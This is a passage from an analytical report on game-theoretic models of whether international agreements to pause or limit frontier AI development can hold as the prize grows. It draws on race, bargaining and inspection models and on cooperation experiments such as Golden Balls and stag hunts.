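The results so far assume that the victims of a violation can retaliate. Members of a cartel can't do so if one firm makes a discovery that drives its rivals out of the market. If such a discovery arrives with probability ρ in each period, whether or not anyone cheats, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.5/(1 − ρ). The threshold is 0.71 when ρ is 30 percent, and no amount of patience is enough when ρ is 50 percent. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that collusion is less of a concern in markets driven by innovation.

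AI may be worse, because cheating can itself produce the decisive discovery. Suppose a defector succeeds with probability s and, since nobody can then punish it, gets T in every later period. If it fails, both sides race and it gets R in every later period. Leaving aside the time the attempt takes, defecting pays when

s > (C − R)/(T − R).

The discount factor drops out because a state discounts permanent victory and permanent restraint at the same rate. Patience therefore no longer protects the agreement, and neither does steady growth in all payoffs. With T = 5, a state needs more than a 50 percent chance of success to defect. This threshold falls to 10 percent with T = 21 and 2 percent with T = 101. If the defector might lose control of its own AI, T is lower and the thresholds are higher, perhaps by a lot.

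This exception matters most for AI, but it is unclear how much of AI it covers. A secret lead in hacking would be valuable, but the other side could respond with sanctions, attacks or a programme of its own. To escape punishment altogether, the winner would need a system that could disable a rival's nuclear forces, including submarines at sea, or one that improved so fast that the rival could never catch up. People expect superintelligence to have these properties, but today's models have neither. The threat of retaliation should therefore work much better for limits on present-day AI than when one more advance might decide the contest.

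### A race that ends when AGI arrives

The RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, which earlier gave the condition for a one-off decision to accelerate, has a repeated version with this kind of ending. In each round, with probability p, AGI doesn't arrive and each country collects an interim return on its partial progress, written here as C, T, R or S. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives and the game ends. The final payoffs (A, B and the catastrophe cost c) and the slower country's chance of winning, x, are the same as in the one-off game.

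If each country has to pick one pace and stick to it, mutual restraint is stable only when

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − T.

When the prize outweighs the danger, the left side is positive, so C, the interim return from holding back, must exceed T, the return from accelerating alone, which is a demanding condition.

Countries that can respond to each other's past conduct have an easier task. With a grim trigger, restraint holds when

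p/(1 − p) × (C − R) + c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(T − R).

The left side contains the interim returns that a race would forfeit and the danger that restraint avoids. The right side is the gain from one round of acceleration. When AGI is far off, p is close to 1, so the first term dominates and restraint holds as long as C is larger than R.

In an example with invented numbers, the approach of AGI threatens the agreement more than growth in the prize does. Suppose C = 3, T = 5 and R = 1, as before, and A − B = 100, x = 0.3 and c = 5. A single round is then a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 23 and the right side is 5.6, so restraint holds comfortably. The prize could grow more than ninefold before restraint failed. But if the chance of AGI rises to about a third per round, restraint fails even if the prize does not grow.

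Two assumptions are questionable. The first is that mutual restraint brings better interim returns than a race. Companies have made little or no profit at the frontier, which supports this, but customers and armies do gain from better models, and a government that counts those gains might put R above C. The second is that AGI is equally likely to arrive at either pace. If acceleration brings it sooner, the other country has less time to punish a defector. Abraham and colleagues also hold p constant. They list this as a limitation because accumulated knowledge may make AGI more likely with every round, and in the example that increase is what ends restraint.

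A failed agreement might also lead to something worse than a race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a single-round game between the United States and China in which each country's dominant choice is to sabotage the other, although cooperation would bring the highest growth. The prospect of sabotage lowers R, which strengthens the threat behind an agreement. With T = 5 and C = 3, a fall in R from 1 to −1 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33.

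### Promises from a state that is about to win

A state on the verge of superintelligence might try to reassure its rival by promising to share the gains. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains why the rival may not believe the promise. In Powell's model, two states divide a stream of benefits. Either can go to war, which destroys a fraction d of the stream but locks in a share that reflects the attacker's strength at the time. A rising state would like to promise the other a generous share in future, but both sides know it will want to break that promise once it is strong. So the declining state attacks if power is shifting by more in one period than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting.

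For very patient states the condition is simple. If the rising state's chance of winning a war is about to increase by Δ, the other attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

A rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough if war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, but no rise is enough if war would destroy half of them.

In this model, both states know each other's strength and intentions, and they still fight. Perfect inspection of a rival's AI project would therefore not remove the motive to attack its data centres, and could strengthen it by showing how close the project is to success. Inspection helps when it makes the parties confident that neither is pulling ahead, because an agreement that keeps them level prevents the shift in power that leads to fighting.

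Powell traces the danger of first strikes to the same source. When attacking first improves the odds of winning, a state that keeps negotiating gives that advantage to its rival, which is itself a shift in power. An AI agreement has the same problem if either side could break out, since each period of compliance gives the other side a chance to go first. Bargaining over strategic assets such as the Golan Heights can also fail, because a concession today weakens a state's position tomorrow. Powell finds that concessions with small effects on power need not lead to war, but a concession that shifts power sharply can. By analogy, a country might accept a gradual change in its share of the world's AI chips but refuse a change that carried its rival past a decisive threshold.

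### Agreeing on the terms

Fearon adds that states must settle on terms before anyone can cheat, which is difficult because they usually have several possible agreements to choose from and disagree about which is best. A freeze on frontier AI today would preserve any American lead, for example, so China might hold out for a cap that lets it draw level. The longer the parties expect an agreement to last, the easier it is to enforce, but the more reason each has to hold out for better terms.

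In Fearon's model two states wait for each other to give way. One state's share is x under the agreement it prefers and y under the other, r is the annual discount rate, and c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without an agreement. If they don't settle at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, yearly losses of 0.5 each without an agreement, and a discount rate of 5 percent, the expected delay in reaching an agreement is a little over two years. If all payoffs grow by 3 percent a year, the effective discount rate falls to 2 percent and the delay rises to five and a half years. This kind of growth therefore makes an agreement easier to keep but slower to reach. Fear of an uncontrolled race shortens the delay. If each side loses 2 a year instead of 0.5, the delay at the original 5 percent discount rate falls to ten months.

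Lopsided terms are also harder to enforce, because the side with the worse deal has more to gain by breaking it. If both governments believe that no agreement could be enforced, they have no reason to negotiate seriously. They can hold out indefinitely, or sign whatever is on offer without intending to keep it. Governments that accept the rising-cost argument may therefore never try for an agreement, even one that would have held.

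## Models of an AI pause between two states

The games so far treat each payoff as a single number. Researchers who model AI directly break the payoffs into parts, such as the prize for winning, the harm from losing control and the chance of catching a cheat. This lets them raise the prize alone and see whether an agreement survives. Their results differ, largely because their models make different assumptions about whether a state that complies keeps a claim on the growing prize.

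### An early race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out a model, which later authors still build on, of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

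If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety). With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Increasing the number of teams to five raises that chance to 80 percent, while halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero.

In this example, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if two fully hostile teams can see each other's capabilities, because a team with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Inspectors who reveal how close two countries' capabilities are could therefore do harm if the agreement later collapses into a race.

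Armstrong and colleagues fix the value of success at 1, so the prize cannot grow directly in their model, but a larger prize can be represented as greater enmity (e). Suppose a team values its own success at 2 and a rival's at 1, which gives e = 0.5. If its own success becomes worth 4 and the rival's stays at 1, e rises to 0.75, and the risk with two uninformed teams goes from zero to 33 percent. If both values double, e and the risk stay the same. As in the RAND model, the danger comes from the gap between winning and losing. The teams cannot make an agreement, however, so the model cannot show whether one would last.

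### Measuring catastrophe against the prize

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, adapt this approach to two states that each choose between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. Four quantities decide the outcome:

- The capability gap sets each state's chance of winning when both make the same choice.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W.
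- The cost of uncontrolled AI is how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good a safe win is. The paper calls it C, but K avoids confusion with the payoff from mutual restraint.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead or a sprint improves a state's chances.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and wins causes none. They base the 15 percent figure on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

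If two equally capable states both pause, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, each has an even chance of eventually winning. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82 percent, a gain of about 32 points. It also takes on a 12 percent chance of catastrophe (15 percent of 82), in which it loses the win and a further K. Racing alone is therefore worthwhile when 0.12 × (1 + K) is less than 0.32, that is, when K is below about 1.6.

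A second threshold applies when the rival is already racing. Pausing would then cut a state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent, so it pauses only if K is above about 8.9. The paper's formulas give these thresholds for evenly matched states in the three settings that it plots:

| Setting | A mutual pause is stable if K is above | A state pauses even against a racer if K is above |
|---|---|---|
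| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The two thresholds separate three situations that Roussel and colleagues call strategic worlds. In Preemption, below the first threshold, both states race. Trust, between the two thresholds, is a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, above the second threshold, each state pauses whatever the other does.

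The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time at equal speeds, and K is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The laggard gives up only a 12 percent chance of winning for a 38 percent chance. A pause that preserves both states' positions is worth less to the state that is behind, so the laggard is harder to keep in the pause here, whereas in the repeated game the leader was.

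A rising opportunity cost of restraint lowers K, which is a ratio. If the value of a safe win doubles and a catastrophe stays as bad as before, K halves. Two equal states with K = 2 are in the Trust world and can keep a pause, but this doubling lowers K to 1 and puts them in Preemption. If the loser's payoff doesn't grow with the winner's, W also rises, and the threshold rises while K falls.

This effect has a limit. K cannot fall below zero however large the prize gets, and even at K = 0 a state that races alone has a 12 percent chance of losing the win itself. If racing carried a risk above about 39 percent instead of 15, with the same gain in speed, a mutual pause between equal states would be stable at any size of prize. This is because a state that pauses keeps its even chance of winning later, so a larger prize also makes complying more valuable.

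The formulas assume that two states that pause still reach superintelligence, that one of them wins, and that neither loses anything through delay. The "pause" they describe is therefore a slow and perfectly safe race. A moratorium that kept superintelligence out of reach for decades would give neither state the prize, so the temptation to break it would be larger than these thresholds suggest.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines how much the winner's advantage contributes to speed among three competing companies. Competing for this advantage accounts for 44 to 65 percent of the extra catastrophe risk that racing creates compared with a common rule, depending on the assumed danger. The rest comes mainly from each company bearing only part of the harm it risks.

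### Whether fear is keeping up

Roussel and colleagues reply to the pessimists that governments act on perceived costs, and that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite the open letter of March 2023, in which more than 30,000 signers called for a six-month pause, and a statement two months later whose signers ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments followed with a US executive order on AI safety, a declaration by 28 countries at Bletchley Park, and a network of national safety institutes.

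This shows that concern rose sharply in 2023, but it is weak evidence of a trend since then. The opinion polls in the paper asked the public different questions at different times, so they don't form a series, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Later events fit the paper's claim better. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that in September 2026 the heads of leading American AI companies backed slower development, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support international work on the tools for slowing it. But the White House accord that six companies signed that month sets no limit on the speed of development, and Gan concludes that it will not slow the race.

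This evidence also doesn't match the variable it is supposed to support. K measures how bad a catastrophe would be, and people who already expect extinction can hardly raise that estimate much. Surveys and open letters mostly track how likely people think a catastrophe is, which the model holds fixed at 15 percent. Letting that probability rise would help the paper's case. If governments came to believe that racing carried a 30 percent risk, with the same gain in speed, the first threshold for equal states would fall from 1.6 to 0.3. A pause could then survive a prize several times as large.

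The stability of a pause therefore depends on whether governments' fear of AI grows as fast as the prize they see in it. Nobody has measured either of these perceptions. AI revenue and results on cyber tests suggest that the prize has grown quickly. Official concern has also grown since 2023, with reversals, but it has not produced an agreement that limits AI capability.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that fear can stop a race once it has begun. In its model, two players each decide when to deploy AGI, and a catastrophe ruins them both. A player faces the same harm from a catastrophe whether it deploys first or waits for its rival to deploy, so that harm doesn't affect its choice. A worse catastrophe therefore lowers the expected value of deployment without making either player wait longer. This widens what Tan calls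 the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss.

The cancellation, like the Lowy Institute's argument, holds only if the rival will impose the danger anyway, as Tan assumes. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18 percent chance of winning safely, so enough fear will make it pause. Rising fear probably does more to preserve an existing pause than to start one.

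### An agreement with paid inspections

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the agreement itself, including what the parties will pay to enforce it. One country is six months ahead of the other. Both stop capability research for a planned 36 months and continue safety research. At a given review date, each decides whether to keep its promise or secretly resume capability research. If inspectors detect cheating in time, the other country can resume its own programme.

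In the formulas, Y is the value of surviving, regardless of who controls AI, and Z is the additional value of controlling it. Each country gets half of Z if both pause or both race. A country that cheats successfully gets all of it. Development costs c and pausing costs d. The chance of catastrophe is p₀ if neither country advances, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do.

| Payoff | Formula | Value in Gan's example |
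|---|---|---|
| T (defecting alone) | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c | 3.2 |
| C (mutual restraint) | (1 − p₀)(Y + Z/2) − d | 2.5 |
| R (mutual race) | (1 − p₂)(Y + Z/2) − c | 1.0 |
| S (holding back alone) | (1 − p₁)Y − d | 0.6 |

The example sets Y = 1, Z = 4, c = 0.8 and d = 0.2, with catastrophe risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent. These values create a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race if there are no inspections.

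The first requirement is deterrence. Let m be the rate at which inspectors would detect a cheat, in findings per month, and let w be the response window in months. They catch the cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat that they catch ends up in a mutual race and gets R, and one that they miss gets T. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w.

In the example the logarithm is 0.383, so with a window of 12 months, m has to be at least 0.032, or about one finding every 31 months. The rate can be this low because a 32 percent chance of getting caught is enough to deter cheating. A successful cheat gains only 0.7 over complying, and one that gets caught loses 1.5. The required probability equals (T − C)/(T − R), which is also the lowest discount factor that sustains restraint in a repeated game.

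But at this level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. A government that distrusts its rival's judgement may want much better odds. Reducing the cheat's chance of success to 10 percent would require monitoring six times as intense, which neither country in the example would pay for.

What they will pay is the second requirement, participation. Each unit of m costs each country 27, and a country joins only if this cost is no more than its gain from cooperation, C − R. With a gain of 1.5, m can be at most 0.056. Deterrence sets a minimum for monitoring and participation sets a maximum, and the two meet when the response window is

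27 × 0.383 / 1.5 = 6.89 months.

If the victim of a violation has less time to respond than what Gan calls the critical window, the agreement is not worth what it takes to deter the violation.

The follower's window shrinks during the pause because its stock of computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later reaches the frozen frontier sooner. A programme that starts when the pause begins needs 12 months, one that starts a year later needs 8.6 months, and one that starts two years later needs 5.7 months. The window falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9, and from then on the game no longer supports cooperation. By comparison, the AI Futures Project's Plan A would have a pause last five years.

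The date depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the date moves forward to month 10.9. Closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so at the original monitoring cost no agreement could begin.

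All of these dates depend on invented national payoffs. Gan states that no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z, and holds them fixed throughout the pause. The model also assumes that a follower wins decisively as soon as it passes the frozen frontier. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start overtakes the leader, but the leader still completes its development first after the scheduled restart. The payoff T is therefore right only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps as a chance to attack.

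### When control becomes more valuable

Gan holds the payoffs fixed, so the published dates leave out the effect that the rising-cost argument predicts. To include it, the table below applies Gan's formulas to other values of Z, with everything else unchanged. Only the row for Z = 4 gives Gan's own figures. The dates in the last column are interpolated between the catch-up times in Gan's paper.

| Value of control (Z) | Temptation (T − C) | Gain from cooperation (C − R) | Detection probability needed | Critical window (months) | Cooperation possible until about month |
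|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 1.35 | 21% | 4.6 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 32% | 6.9 | 19 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 50% | 8.9 | 11 |
| 16 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 60% | 7.4 | 17 |
| 32 | 10.5 | 5.7 | 65% | 4.9 | 28 |

A more valuable prize first makes the agreement harder to sustain and then easier. When Z doubles from 4 to 8, the temptation triples but the gain from cooperation rises by only 40 percent, so the countries need more time to respond. As Z rises further, the required detection probability levels off, approaching but never exceeding 70 percent, because the temptation and the penalty now grow almost in proportion. The countries also become increasingly willing to pay for inspections, since they have more to lose from a race. With Z = 32 they would pay for almost four times as much monitoring as with Z = 4.

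Faster growth in Z can therefore help the agreement survive. If Z starts at 4 and doubles every year, cooperation fails in about month 11, well before month 19. If Z instead quadruples every year, the critical window peaks after about six months, when the follower still needs more than ten months to catch up, and the agreement survives at that date and the later ones in Gan's range. This calculation treats each review as a separate game, as Gan does, so the governments respond to the current value of Z and not to its expected growth.

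This recovery offers little reassurance because it happens only if each country that complies keeps half of Z, so that C rises along with T. If the countries instead expect a pause to withhold the prize indefinitely and a race to waste it, C and R stay at 2.5 and 1.0. T then has to rise only from 3.2 to about 3.9 before deterrence becomes too expensive even on the first day. With the same formulas and inspectors, an increase of less than a quarter in T alone does more damage than an eightfold increase in a prize that the parties expect to share.

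Rising monitoring costs would also undo the recovery. If the cost per unit grows in proportion to Z, then doubling Z to 8 pushes the critical window to almost 18 months, longer than the follower's window ever is. Inspectors' salaries need not rise with the value of controlling AI. The security risk of inspections might, because a rival's inspectors can learn more from a more valuable laboratory, but Gan leaves this risk out of the game. Monitoring would also cost more if research became easier to hide, for example by needing fewer chips.

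A growing danger has the opposite effect, at least at first. If Z is 8 and the risk of catastrophe rises from 20 to 30 percent with one country advancing, and from 40 to 60 percent with both advancing, the critical window falls from 8.9 months to less than three. Cheating becomes less attractive and a race much worse, so a smaller chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, and both countries will pay more for detection. Premise 3 of the rising-cost argument rules this case out.

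### A threat too dangerous to carry out

The same danger can also disarm the agreement. A country that catches its rival cheating has to prefer a mutual race (R) to waiting while the rival advances (S), or its threat to resume is empty. In Gan's formulas, resuming is worthwhile only if

(1 − p₂)Z/2 > c − d + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

The left side is the share of control that a country recovers, weighted by its chance of surviving to use it. The right side is the extra cost of development plus the extra risk to everything else the country values. With the original numbers, the recovered share is worth 1.2 and the extra cost and risk come to only 0.8, which makes the threat credible. If the risks rise to 30 and 60 percent and Z stays at 4, the left side falls to 0.8 and the right side rises to 0.9, so the victim would rather let the cheat win. A country that understands this can cheat without fearing inspectors.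 If Z is 8 at these higher risks, the threat is credible again because control is worth the extra danger.

Gan reports the same problem when the game uses risks from a full simulation of AI development. The simulation starts from an AI Futures Project scenario in which full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The risk is 80 percent with a race between the two countries and 2.3 percent with a completed pause. At first, the leader would not respond to a violation by racing, so no amount of monitoring deters violations. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat of one credible. Cooperation is then possible until month 10.4, when the shrinking window ends it.

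If full-speed development carries only a 25 percent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that they stop paying for inspections almost immediately. If monitoring costs half as much, they keep paying for it until month 5.3.

These results suggest that fear does not always make an agreement more stable. Fear of being the only state to race lowers T, which always helps. Fear of a mutual race makes the punishment harsher but also makes the victim less willing to inflict it. An agreement could avoid this problem with penalties that don't require anyone to resume dangerous research.

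Safety work during the pause can also make the agreement last longer. If both countries commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, Gan estimates that the risk under mutual restraint falls by about a third. In the original example, this raises C from 2.5 to 2.6 and extends cooperation from month 18.9 to month 25.5. A country that cheats has to lose this benefit, because safety research that also protected a defector would raise T.

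### Growth in profits and slow detection

Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-maximising firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of development. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows exponentially with its own capability, at rate α, and shrinks with its rival's, at rate β.

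In the simplest version, the hazard of a disaster is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If λ is above (1 − g)α, a permanent race is not an equilibrium. Between these two cutoffs, either a permanent race or a safe pace can be an equilibrium, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

Doubling profits at every level of capability changes neither cutoff. The cutoffs depend on how steeply profit rises with the next step in capability. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so firms that face a hazard of 0.9 can pace. If α rises to 3, the lower cutoff becomes 1 and they can't. Here too, the threat to a pause comes from the value of the next model rather than the value of existing ones.

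Steeper profits also leave less time for detection. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm hide its progress for a fixed period, during which it can build a lead without provoking a response. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs and below the level that would make a race unattractive on its own, pacing survives only if this period is short enough. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 3, their formula gives a maximum period of 0.61, where one unit of time is how long a firm at full speed needs to gain one unit of capability. If α, the steepness of profits, rises 15 percent, from 2 to 2.3, the maximum falls by more than half, to 0.28.

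Faster detection can make it harder for rivals to stop racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm can stop for good but learns only after a delay whether the other has stopped. When news is very slow, endless racing can sustain itself because neither firm can rely on the other to follow if it stops. But when the firms partly trust each other, somewhat faster news can make each prefer to let the other stop first, so a promise to stop together breaks down. Stopping sustains itself again only when detection is faster still. This problem arises in getting two racers to stop, and a treaty that starts on a fixed date avoids part of it.

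### The head start of the first defector

Detection speed also depends on the kind of control an agreement uses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies AI chips with a built-in security processor that could prove to outsiders what a chip has computed or block forbidden computations. The paper compares how much the first state to defect would gain under each design.

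Their model sets the value of keeping the agreement at 1. Winning a race is worth U. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability q, and the first state to defect otherwise wins with probability f, the agreement is stable when

U × (1 − q) × f < 1.

With U = 1.5 and q = 10 percent, f has to stay below 74 percent. A state would benefit from defecting only if it expected a large head start. Aarne and Petrie think their chips would expose a violation soon enough to prevent such a head start.

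The conclusion depends heavily on U. The chosen value of 1.5 is a compromise between states that care only about keeping what they have, for which U is close to 1, and states that value every additional resource equally, for which U might be anywhere from 2 to 10. At U = 2, the highest tolerable f falls to 56 percent. Above about 2.2, a state would rather race even with no head start, so it has no reason to sign. Because the value of the agreement stays at 1 as U rises, this model has none of the recovery that appears in Gan's formulas at high stakes.

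Enough danger can offset a large U. If q is above 1 − 1/U, even a state that is certain to win does not benefit from defecting. This threshold is 33 percent for U = 1.5 and 67 percent for U = 3. The paper prints the condition as q > 1/U, which looks like an error because it doesn't follow from the formula above.

Treating defeat as equal to catastrophe also makes the agreement look somewhat more stable than it is. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on f in their main example drops from 74 to 68 percent.

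With chips that only verify, inspectors learn of a violation quickly, and the other side can immediately redirect its own unrestricted chips to the race. The first defector therefore gains little, and f stays close to one half. However, a collapse would be sudden and violent, because both sides could immediately use their large amounts of computing power for whatever the agreement had banned. That prospect raises q, which makes the agreement safer to rely on but also makes its collapse more harmful.

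Chips that enforce a set of rules are harder to misuse, since changing the rules requires signatures from several states. But if one state secretly finds a way around the lock, it can advance while its rivals remain bound by theirs. A flaw in the software could unlock a very large number of chips at once, so f might be much higher than under verification alone, and the stricter technology would then make the agreement less stable. Aarne and Petrie see one exception, though they do not find it plausible at present. If a state could win outright within hours of breaking the rules, a rival's ability to respond quickly would be useless, and only a lock would help.

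Their condition also applies to the decision to join. With U = 1.5, a leading state with an 80 percent chance of winning the race gains from the agreement only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent. A leader that puts the risk lower would refuse equal terms, though the laggard could offer concessions that make the agreement worth more to the leader.

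## Experiments, crisis exercises and opinion polls

In the models so far, each side works out its payoffs and picks the best option, but people often behave differently. When strangers play a single prisoner's dilemma for money, roughly half of them cooperate, although each would earn more by defecting. An agreement on AI cannot rely on this willingness to cooperate if it fades as the amount of money grows.

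### A television game with large prizes

Laboratory experiments rarely offer more than a few hundred dollars. To study larger sums, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, analysed *Golden Balls*, a British television show that ran from 2007 to 2009. Each episode started with four contestants, two were voted out, and a random draw then set the jackpot. The last two, who had not met before the show, talked briefly, and then each secretly chose to split or steal. If both split, each got half the jackpot; if only one stole, that contestant took all of it; and if both stole, neither got anything.

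The data cover 574 decisions in 287 episodes. Jackpots ranged from £2.85 to £100,150, with a mean of £13,416 and a median of £4,300, which was almost eleven weeks of median British earnings at the time. Contestants chose to split in 53 percent of decisions. For jackpots up to £500, the figure was 73 percent. Cooperation fell to about 45 percent as the stakes rose, but showed no clear further decline above £1,500, which was a low jackpot by the show's standards.

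Contestants treated a prize of £500 surprisingly lightly, given that it was more than a typical week's pay. Van den Assem and colleagues suggest that it looked like "peanuts" next to the sums contestants had heard about earlier in the episode. Before the draw, the host always announced the highest jackpot still possible. In the early episodes, doubling this maximum raised the chance of splitting by more than 12 percentage points, even when the actual jackpot was the same. The effect disappeared in later episodes, probably because contestants had by then watched the show and knew what a normal jackpot was.

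Governments might also judge a capability against what they expect from future AI. A state that expects superintelligence may see little loss in giving up a slightly better coding model, even one worth billions. But this is only an analogy, and the effect was weaker among contestants who knew the game better.

About half of the contestants in the show explicitly promised to split, and they were 31 percentage points more likely to split than those who didn't. Yet contestants who heard such a promise were no more likely to split themselves. This makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player gains from stealing only if the other player splits. Reassurance is more useful in a stag hunt. Grudges had more effect than promises, as contestants were about 21 points less likely to split with someone who had earlier voted to remove them.

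The decline in cooperation at higher stakes may not be general. Studies of an American show with a similar final found that cooperation hardly varied with the size of the prize, and a study of a Dutch one found some evidence that cooperation rose with it. Laboratory experiments with stakes of up to several months' wages have mostly found no effect. The contestants on *Golden Balls* were also an unusual group, since producers picked them at auditions to get a mix of characters, and they made their choice in front of a television audience.

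The payoffs in *Golden Balls* make its results harder to apply to states than the contestants do. A larger jackpot raises both T (the whole jackpot) and C (half of it), so the results don't show what happens when T rises alone. A contestant who expects the other to steal also loses nothing by splitting, because R and S are both zero, but a state that holds back while its rival builds a decisive weapon could lose a great deal. The show therefore tests greed but not the fear of being left behind, which may be the stronger motive for governments.

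### Stakes that rise step by step

Contestants on *Golden Balls* made a single decision, whereas the parties to an AI agreement would decide repeatedly while the stakes grew. In *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) studied the simplest version of this, a prisoner's dilemma played twice with the same partner. The stakes of the two rounds always added up to 10, but the split between rounds varied. In a round with stakes of x, each player got 3x if both cooperated and x if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 4x and the partner got nothing.

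In five sessions, a computer chose at random how to divide the total between the two rounds. In three others, each player proposed a division and the computer picked one of the two. Under both methods, pairs earned most when close to two-thirds of the total was in the second round. A small first round lets people test a partner while risking little. It also gives selfish players a reason to cooperate at first, because a partner who has seen them cooperate is more likely to do so in the larger second round.

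This second effect limits how far the stakes should rise. If almost all the stakes are in the second round, almost everyone cooperates in the first, including those who plan to defect later. Players then learn little about their partners from early cooperation, and the temptation to defect in the second round is large. An AI agreement could have the same weakness. If a state complies for years with limits on models of modest value, its rival learns little about whether it will still comply when superintelligence is within reach.

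Players gradually discovered the benefit of starting small. In the sessions with 20 games, the share who usually proposed a smaller first round rose from 36 percent in the first six games to 54 percent in the last six. In the last ten games, pairs whose players chose the division themselves earned 10 percent more than pairs with random divisions, and 19 percent more when the division was fairly even. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that a proposal reveals something about the person who makes it.

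But players did not cooperate much to begin with. A pair that always defects earns 20 in total, and a pair that always cooperates earns 60. With random divisions, pairs averaged 28.4 over all games and 24.4 in the last ten. When players proposed the divisions, pairs averaged about 26.9 in the last ten games, so even they missed, on average, more than four-fifths of the possible gain from cooperating.

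An experiment at Renmin University of China in July 2010 found far more cooperation in a stag hunt, a game in which nobody gains by being the only one to hold back. The 256 participants, mostly students from Beijing, played in fixed groups of four. In each period everyone received 20 points and chose whether to contribute a set stake. If all four contributed, each got back double the stake. Otherwise, the contributors lost their stakes.

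The researchers compared three paths to the same high stake, with 18 groups on each. Players knew the current stake but not the later ones, and could not communicate.

| Stakes in periods 1 to 6 | Stake in periods 7 to 12 | Groups in which everyone contributed in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| 14 throughout | 14 | 17% |
| 2 throughout | 14 | 33% |
| Rising from 2 to 12 in steps of 2 | 14 | 61% |

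(In two of the 18 sessions the high stake was 12.)

Whatever the stake, a player who cares only about average earnings should contribute if there is at least a 50 percent chance that all three others will. If the others decide independently, each must be about 79 percent likely to contribute. The gradual path succeeded because it changed what players expected of each other. They trusted the others with a small stake, saw that everyone contributed, and then trusted them with a slightly larger one. A sudden jump from 2 to 14 broke much of that trust, even after six periods.

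The trust did not transfer well to strangers. When the researchers reshuffled the groups, players from the gradual path were at first 12 percentage points more likely to contribute than the others. They became less willing to contribute once they found that their new partners did not always do so.

The experiments differ from the argument about rising opportunity cost in how the payoffs change as the stakes grow.

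| Game | T | C | R | S | Temptation (T − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Golden Balls*, jackpot J | J | J/2 | 0 | 0 | J/2, grows |
| Two-round dilemma, round worth x | 4x | 3x | x | 0 | x, grows |
| Stag hunt in Beijing, stake s | 20 | 20 + s | 20 | 20 − s | −s, falls |
| Rising-cost argument | grows | fixed | fixed | fixed | grows |

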